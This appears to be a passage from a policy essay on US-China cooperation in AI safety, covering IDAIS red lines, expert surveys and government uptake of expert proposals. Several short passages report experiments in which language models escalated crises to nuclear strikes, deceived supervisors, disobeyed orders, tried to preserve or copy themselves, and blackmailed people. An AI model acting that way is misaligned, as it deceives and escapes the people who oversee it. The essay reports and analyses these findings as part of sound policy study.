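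Fujimoto and Benz explain why it is harder to agree on common tests in AI safety than in arms control. Inspectors in the 1980s and 1990s measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Any trained expert could check the reading. No measurement of an AI system is yet as widely accepted. Of Haas's four criteria, the evidence is thinnest for shared notions of validity.

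### What rivals can share safely

Some tests are also risky to share. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas of safety research and asked what could go wrong if the United States and China worked on them together. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help one side catch up, expose other national secrets, or give somebody the chance to plant a hidden flaw. They concluded that two of the areas carry less risk than the others:

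- **Verification**, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system or a data centre, is among the safer areas. It mostly confirms what one side has already declared, so it need not reveal how to build anything. Inspectors might still learn too much about a rival's chips.
- **Protocols**, such as common rules for reporting accidents, are also relatively safe because they write down what both sides already know.
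- **Infrastructure**, such as shared computers, is harder, since people can use the same machines to build more powerful systems.
- **Evaluations** are harder too. To find out the worst a system can do, testers look for ways to get the most out of it, and a rival could use those methods to improve its own systems. Tests for help with cyberattacks or weapons may also involve secrets.

The researchers do not rule out the last two. A test of whether a model gives false or biased answers, for example, carries little risk. But the tests from which governments would learn most about catastrophic danger are among the hardest to share. If Bucknall and colleagues are right, shared notions of validity will probably develop first on the less dangerous questions.

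The Cold War set a precedent for sharing safety technology without sharing much else. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

### The measures they propose

The policy enterprise is easier to document. Over five meetings the IDAIS signatories have asked for:

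- compulsory registration of the most powerful models, including open-source copies;
- independent audits, records of AI accidents and government monitoring of large data centres;
- red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses them;
- proof from developers, before release and during training, that their systems will stay within those lines;
- access to world markets only for countries whose rules pass an international audit;
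- agreements on what to do in an emergency;
- an international body to coordinate standards and verification;
- at least a third of AI research budgets for safety;
- joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

The list has developed in a fairly orderly way. The 2023 signatories asked for red lines without specifying any, and participants at the Beijing meeting then proposed five. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants in Venice then worked on how to enforce them. This work led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which also urges states to support safety institutes and independent research on verification.

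Outside these meetings, Bengio, Russell and Zeng have all backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call urges governments to set clear limits on how people develop and use AI, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

The Beijing red lines are still a much vaguer agenda for negotiators than the arms controllers' was. Halperin's 1968 plan limited launchers, which satellites could count, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI system has "unduly" increased its power. The Beijing signatories recognised this and asked for ways to test each line before any system was likely to cross it.

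### How the Chinese association began

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its backers called it China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They give most of the credit for the association to Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements.

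These four did not get their concerns from IDAIS. Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

The main thing China took from abroad was the idea of an AI safety institute. After the Oxford meeting, Chinese officials and scientists attended the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to welcome the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. The eventual result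 was a network that included groups from both cities, so the government did not have to choose between them.

The text that the association presented in Paris was closely tied to the earlier meetings. It called for scientific consensus on red lines and for early warning of systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for the world to know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The Beijing statement had called for nearly the same thing in nearly the same words eleven months earlier.

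This is good evidence of diffusion among experts, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government shares their beliefs. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association largely to have a voice in international talks. They found no separate staff or budget for it, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order.

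### Research talks that outlasted official ones

Li argues in the China Focus essay that US-Chinese cooperation on AI policy collapsed after January 2025 while cooperation on research grew. The main evidence is that meetings continued. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and published a glossary, updated in January 2026, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules.

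Li gives several reasons for this resilience. Both countries face the same technical dangers, and no established international body assesses them. Many of the people involved have worked together for years. Private foundations pay for much of the work, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when they lost interest.

The talks' survival is ambiguous evidence, however. A government has little reason to stop talks it can ignore, and Li admits that the results seldom reach American policymakers. A list of meetings also doesn't prove that the community is growing. Joint papers would be a better measure. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and has kept that position. But most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-author, and the figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which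 the data were incomplete, so they can't show what happened after official relations worsened.

Li also points out that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal judgement or the state's position, a problem Soviet and American scientists would have recognised. Their Chinese colleagues may well have similar doubts about experts who work for American companies.

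### AI systems as members

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers and arms control specialists to form an epistemic community to reduce the dangers of military AI. They take the concept from Adler, and follow Cross in including military officers, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as scientists. They suggest that AI systems might also take part, because the newest ones are getting better at cooperating and could help rival states manage conflicting aims and keep an arms control agreement stable. They propose this as a subject for research, not as something governments should try now.

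Their definition makes the idea easier to accept than Haas's would, because it leaves out principled beliefs. They define a community as experts who share knowledge, ways of validating it and objectives. An AI system can plainly hold knowledge and apply a test. It is much less clear whether it can hold a value or only produce sentences about one, and the other members would have no agreed way to find out.

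A further objection comes from experiments cited in their own paper, in which language models playing national leaders escalated crises, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. In later experiments, some models deceived their supervisors or disobeyed orders. If the experts' task is to decide whether such systems are trustworthy, they can't rely on the systems' agreement as evidence. Agreement between two copies of the same model would be even weaker evidence, since both would probably make the same mistakes.

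AI systems could still be useful as tools. One might translate between the American and Chinese delegations, or work out what each side's assumptions imply, while the human experts remained responsible for the conclusions. Even then, each government would want to know who had trained the system.

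## The case that AI experts lack the shared beliefs

Ten people form the regular core of the IDAIS meetings. Many thousands of others work on AI, and some of them doubt that it will ever escape human control, or think the question distracts from harm AI already does. If the people who understand AI best disagree about what it is likely to do, a government that follows the IDAIS signatories has picked one group of experts over another. Haas's theory would then explain little, because the government would have chosen whom to believe on political grounds.

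### Two routes from capability to loss of control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change almost everything people do, as electricity and the internet did, but only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear loss of control about what follows as AI systems become more capable. Those who fear loss of control think capability brings power. They expect a system that plans and persuades better than its operators to find ways round their restrictions, so they think its makers have to give it the right goals beforehand, which researchers call alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat capability and power as separate. They argue that a system gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, machines or other people, and that people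 can refuse to connect it, add checks or disconnect it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay comparing the two views, treats Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram of these causal chains as the main point of disagreement.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling a system is enough even if nobody has aligned its goals. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones to remove the kind of obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down.

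Experiments have not settled how likely people are to lose control of AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recorded that experts had no consensus on the question. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported that AI systems in controlled tests had tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves elsewhere and blackmail people. These results are strong evidence that AI can behave this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept them and still expect a sensible company to give such a system little authority. They would have more trouble explaining evidence that companies hand over authority quickly and then struggle to take it back.

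Other researchers, who often call their field AI ethics, give priority to present harms such as discrimination by automated systems and the loss of privacy. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include this work. They find that safety researchers often talk about their field more narrowly. The broad definition might end a dispute over names, but it would also make an epistemic community harder to identify, because people who share the goal of preventing harm may not share beliefs about its causes.

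### What the surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another, largely because they ask different questions. The best figure for those who doubt that the researchers share beliefs comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). The team kept 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online, surveyed in June and July 2024. The questionnaire was only in English, and 8 per cent of those who named a country worked in China.

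The 3 per cent figure for existential risk understates concern about control, because the team counted worries about alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent) separately. The four categories together come to about 10 per cent, close to the figure for malicious use, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. The question also asked for a single greatest worry, and someone who thinks AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending civilisation may still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening.

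An older survey left the opposite impression. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that many questions assumed the perspective of people who believe in existential risk.

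Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent, so especially worried respondents can't have produced it. This answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the figure less impressive as expert knowledge, because researchers who have hardly thought about a question are guessing at the answer. Grace also puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues at 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they used came from 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited.

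The newest large study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025 the researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. When each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. The researchers call the result "dispersion rather than consensus".

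Even so, when experts rated the risks in their own areas, their average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks, if governments and companies carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a very destructive hurricane can cause, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. The experts agreed more about who should act, and for most risks gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They weren't entirely independent of the groups that write the consensus documents. Many panel members also co-wrote the study, whose authors include Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall and Kwan Yee Ng.

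None of these questions asked what would lead to a loss of control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer by asking 111 researchers to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The average ratings were:

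| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

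Field sees two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Judging by the averages, I think the disagreement is narrower. All three groups leaned towards expecting advanced AI to try to preserve itself, but they differed sharply over whether people could switch it off, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. Opinions also overlapped more than the two labels suggest. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed with the last statement and 43 per cent with the one above it, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

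The study is small, though. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and nine in ten of the people Field invited did not reply. Many respondents had barely heard of the safety researchers' main concepts, and those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Field concludes that better explanations would help, but it's also possible that people learned the concepts because they were already worried.

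Individual estimates differ even more. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would not be sensible.

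New evidence can settle some disagreements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. If AI solved one long before 2040, Haas would expect the more doubtful experts to raise their estimates of how fast AI is improving, and a repeat survey could show whether they had.

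### The people who built the field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They think AI safety does have an epistemic community, but one that grew out of a particular set of moral ideas. These include effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

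"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four ways in which the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who meets the community's ideas in a campus reading group, takes a job at an AI company because of them, and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. The people who supply the community's evidence have therefore often already absorbed its assumptions, so their forecasts may mainly show what the community already believes.

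Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes principled beliefs, so he would not object to the experts sharing values. He would object if those values determined what they believed about cause and effect. Ahmed and colleagues say that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", which is close to saying that they do. But their own definition of an epistemic community requires only clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge, so a group could meet it without sharing the causal beliefs that Haas requires.

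Funding adds to the suspicion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to effective altruism and is Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups that deal with advanced AI. The article also quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They fear that the small, like-minded group writing these studies is repeating the mistakes of the ape-language researchers of fifty years ago, whose hopes influenced what they saw. Benjamin Wilson made a similar complaint about Cold War advisers who depended on weapons laboratories.

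Safety researchers defend their publishing habits mainly by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long when AI systems change so quickly. Other AI researchers also post papers before review, partly because peer review in computer science is overloaded. The Montreal professor David Krueger has heard less flattering reasons from safety researchers outside universities. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write academic papers.

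*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct in response to Ahmed and colleagues. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check the community's claims without having to trust its members. This would help, but the same researchers would still choose which questions to study.

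Commercial interests also push in the opposite direction, towards optimism about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Effective altruism explains the field's organisations better than it explains its best-known figures. Hinton, Bengio and Yao had made their names in ordinary computer science long before governments took an interest in AI safety, and Fu Ying came from the Chinese foreign ministry.

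### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually call protection from accidents "safety" and protection from attackers "security". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and officials also use it for the security of the state. An American and a Chinese expert who both call for AI *anquan* may therefore have different dangers in mind.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries, including a Chinese document that shows how much the word can cover. In it, a national standards committee, TC260, tells providers of generative AI to be wary of models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document lists content that incites subversion or violates "core Socialist values" as a main security risk, and requires providers to suspend users who keep asking for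 forbidden material.

The experts in the collection describe loss of control in similar terms. Bengio warned American senators about systems whose goals include keeping themselves running. Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". Scientists at Peking University thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default.

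American and Chinese policymakers differ more on misuse and on which countries to work with. American senators feared that adversaries or terrorists would use AI to make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, while Chinese regulators wrote at length about political content. An American bill proposed setting standards with like-minded countries, but the Chinese government wanted no country left out, which is unsurprising because a like-minded group could exclude China.

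Wasil and Durgin's method could not show how common these fears were, because they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, using terms such as the Chinese for "existential risk". They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

In 2024 China had no plans for a formal safety institute, but its association debuted in February 2025. Zheng Nanning's warning and the Shanghai statement, both from July 2025, add to the evidence from China of concern about control. English usage has moved towards "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that is hard to convey in Chinese. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, dropping "safety" from its name.

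The Chinese word *anquan* can make an agreement on AI cover too much, unlike the Russian *kontrol*, which made arms control sound too limited. A Chinese official could present censorship as compliance with such an agreement, and an American official might refuse to sign for that reason. Negotiators can avoid most of this problem by naming the specific danger. For example, a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval means much the same in both languages. The two sides' priorities are harder to reconcile, and clearer translation may only make the differences more obvious.

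### No Hiroshima for AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, and collected the main objections to doing so. AI is software with many civilian uses, and inspectors can't find it the way they can uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event has united governments about its risks as the bombing of Hiroshima did in 1945.

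The last difference matters most for Adler's theory. After Hiroshima, people didn't need experts to tell them that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. The arms controllers disagreed about a great deal, but they all started from that fact, while AI experts still disagree about whether the worst danger attributed to AI is real.

However, the bomb produced less agreement among experts than this suggests. William Borden and Bernard Brodie drew opposite conclusions from it within about a year. No nuclear war ever tested the arms controllers' own causal beliefs, either. AI safety experts' prediction that a very capable system would resist correction is similarly untested, though they can run experiments on less capable systems.

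The role of private companies is harder to dismiss. Cold War experts could hope to change policy by persuading a president, whose government owned the weapons. AI experts also have to persuade companies, some of which employ them. Adler describes selection as something political leaders do, so his account needs at least one more step to fit AI.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts for describing rivalry, helps people avoid repeating failures and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This defence is reasonable but hard to disprove, because any past policy counts as a lesson, whether it would work for AI or fail. Hatz's review also left out works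 that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so it can't show how often the analogy has misled people.

Some of the works Hatz reviews are attempts at the kind of theory the arms controllers had. One proposes that rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's AI facilities to deter any bid for dominance through AI. Another uses a mathematical model to show that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. A third argues that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability". If that is right, AI experts lack an account of stability that rivals could each apply to their own decisions, like the one Schelling and his colleagues had by 1960.

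### How much disagreement the theory can bear

Doubts about whether AI experts are united enough date back to at least 2020, when Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* noted scepticism that experts on military AI could play the role the ABM specialists had played. But those specialists were also an alliance, whose two factions supported the same measures while disagreeing about why nations arm.

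Haas's distinction between a profession and an epistemic community also answers part of the argument from surveys. AI researchers are a profession, and their disagreements don't rule out an epistemic community among them, just as a divided poll of economists wouldn't rule out the existence of Keynesians. Adler doesn't require a community to begin in several countries at once, so a group of AI experts in one country could satisfy his model if its ideas spread as the American arms controllers' did.

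Even so, some disagreements do more than others to prevent experts from agreeing on policy. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 10 and 50 per cent, and all believe that compulsory testing would halve it. By their estimates, testing would remove 0.5, 5 or 25 percentage points of risk. If they would accept the drawbacks of testing to remove a tenth of a point, all three will support it. A long pause in development might also halve the risk, but if they would accept its greater drawbacks only to remove at least 10 points, the first two will oppose it. A fourth expert who thinks testing has no effect will oppose it however small its drawbacks and however likely a catastrophe seems.

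The theory therefore allows for wide disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, as long as the experts agree on what would reduce the danger and the measures impose little burden. The arms controllers also did best with proposals that imposed little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor favour closer monitoring of AI's failures, which fits the IDAIS request for records of accidents. But they oppose restricting who may have powerful models, so they would probably disagree with anyone who wanted to stop the release of open-source ones. Fu Ying and Bengio already disagree about open-source release.

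Researchers also need to decide who belongs to the community before they measure agreement. Agreement with the 2023 statement on extinction doesn't help identify members, because many people outside the field agree with it too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters did. The ten IDAIS regulars would be a better choice, and researchers could compare their causal diagrams before and after the next major surprise in AI.

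The other limit is the existence of rival experts. If a government can find equally qualified people to recommend what it already wants to do, its own wishes explain the policy, no matter how closely any one group of experts agrees.

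## Whether governments take up what AI safety experts propose

AI experts could influence governments without agreeing with each other, and their agreement would not guarantee influence. Adler separates agreement from influence by placing the production of an idea before its selection by leaders and its diffusion to other countries. One way to test for influence is to date an expert proposal, find the government text that resembles it and see which parts the government kept. The resemblance is weak evidence if the leaders already had the idea or kept only the parts that required no sacrifice from them.

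### Human control over nuclear weapons

In January 2021 the American security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in *AI and International Stability* that nuclear powers agree to strict human control over launch decisions. Two months later the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, advised the US government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022, and in its Nuclear Posture Review that October it promised to keep a human "in the loop". In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

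The idea therefore went from specialists to one government and then to a joint statement with its rival. But the commission described human authorisation as existing American policy. The specialists suggested announcing that policy and asking rivals to join, which did not require Washington to change its aims. Few leaders would object to a rule that leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to them. These specialists also came from defence policy, not from the IDAIS meetings, and the five Beijing red lines do not mention nuclear command.

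In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader promise after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These promises differ, since a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

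### Testing before release

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane, Yoshua Bengio and others, recommended that developers test models for dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. That July, seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with outside testers. In October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. This sequence fits Adler's account, but some of Shevlane's co-authors worked at companies that made the July promise, so the government was partly adopting practices the industry had already begun.

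Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to China Focus. By Haas's before-and-after test, the government had probably never adopted the idea as its own. But testing returned in June 2026, when *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, both favouring evaluation of the most advanced models. In November Bessent expected to exchange testing methods with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

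This return is better evidence of expert influence than Biden's order was, because Trump's officials had strong reason to reject a policy they associated with Biden. But they wanted testing for a somewhat different purpose. The June documents treated AI mainly as a national security issue and emphasized cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and military uses. An official who wants to know what AI can do as a weapon needs tests as much as a scientist who fears losing control of it, so the administration may have adopted the experts' method without sharing their main worry.

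Chinese regulators adopted compulsory testing for their own reasons, largely censorship. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how they spent four years building a system of registration, testing and technical standards. They first used it to control the information that AI produces and spreads, then extended it to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots, and were starting to apply it to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Safety experts in China can therefore add tests to an existing system, while their American colleagues have no comparable one.

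### Systems that improve themselves

In March 2024 the signatories in Beijing declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

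In February 2024, shortly before the Beijing meeting, TC260 had already warned providers about models that copy or modify themselves. The concern therefore predates the meeting, although the later framework could easily be mistaken for a product of it. Experts from universities and companies help write Chinese technical standards, so specialists may well have raised the concern without needing to hear it from the foreign scientists in Beijing.

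TC260 also left out the prohibition the signatories wanted, and its framework is nonbinding guidance. Bessent's November agenda included testing and keeping "human judgment firmly in command", but no limit on self-improvement. Such a limit would slow down whoever accepted it, much as a ban on multiple warheads in 1972 would have made the United States give up its lead.

### A panel that may not recommend policy

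The scientific panel at the United Nations has a clearer origin. In September 2024 an expert advisory body appointed by the secretary-general recommended an international scientific panel on AI. The advisory body's members included Zeng Yi, who later helped start the Chinese safety association. Governments endorsed the proposal the same month, and the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

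Governments took up this proposal within a year but restricted the panel, which may not prescribe policy and does not cover military AI. In Haas's terms, the panel has no policy enterprise, although it could still influence governments by explaining how a danger works.

The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. It objected to more than the names. According to China Focus, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council the previous September that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported multilateral oversight. Chinese officials may believe that AI needs it, but they also benefit from a forum that the United States can't exclude them from.

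### What the official talks have produced

As of spring 2026, the United States and China had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. Yaqi Li, writing in China Focus, doubted that the two governments would agree on any bilateral framework while Trump was in office. After Trump visited Beijing that May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

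The first session took place in September, within a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments agreed on further exchanges and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Their wording is close, but the two governments' accounts of the November meeting differ more:

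| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November, Shenzhen | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control |

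*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, does not mention a military agreement. The omission does not prove that Xi refused one, but it leaves Bessent's television interview as the main evidence of what Xi accepted. The agreed vocabulary is also uncertain. The White House announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

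Both governments now also call for a relationship of "strategic stability", but they apply the nuclear specialists' term to trade and diplomacy in general, without its precise meaning or the theory behind it.

By early December, the talks had produced a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel and an unwritten military pledge. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in September, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

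Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Such uncertainty mattered less for the 1963 hotline, because both superpowers knew what a missile attack was. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test, Washington might regard this as the company's mistake, while Beijing might suspect an attack. Unless the two governments have agreed to report such cases, they may not use the channel when they most need it.

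Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had made a similar suggestion on 3 September, three weeks before the summit, to begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and develop them into a fuller crisis channel. The IDAIS signatories had also asked for emergency arrangements. But Xiao complained that Beijing had not published an agenda and was leaving Washington to suggest many of the topics, and it was Bessent who pressed for the channel before the summit. Xiao was therefore probably supporting an idea already in circulation, which any official who remembered the hotline could have thought of.

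Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know most about the dangers work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the power to act. Haas would expect leaders to close this gap by giving experts posts. But in the dialogue's first months the most visible officials were Bessent and the Chinese commerce ministry, whose main business is trade. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials also value the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that wanted this insight would want to talk even if it thought the experts were wrong about the danger.

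Xiao thinks the obstacles to misuse controls are more political than technical, since experts already discuss them unofficially. This is only partly right, because scientists don't yet have reliable tests for diplomats to exchange.

### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, five days after the summit with Xi, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set.

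Independent audits had been on the IDAIS list since 2023, and the accord includes them but makes them voluntary. Trump's own preferences explain this choice well, because at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Prominent people in technology and politics had been demanding stricter rules for weeks, and the accord allowed him to respond without a new law.

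The experts therefore probably supplied part of the content, while Trump decided how much of it would be binding. Even the experts' contribution is uncertain, because outside audits are ordinary practice in finance and the idea may have come from there. Better evidence of their influence would be a draft showing that Trump's advisers resisted audits until scientists explained why a company's own tests were not enough.

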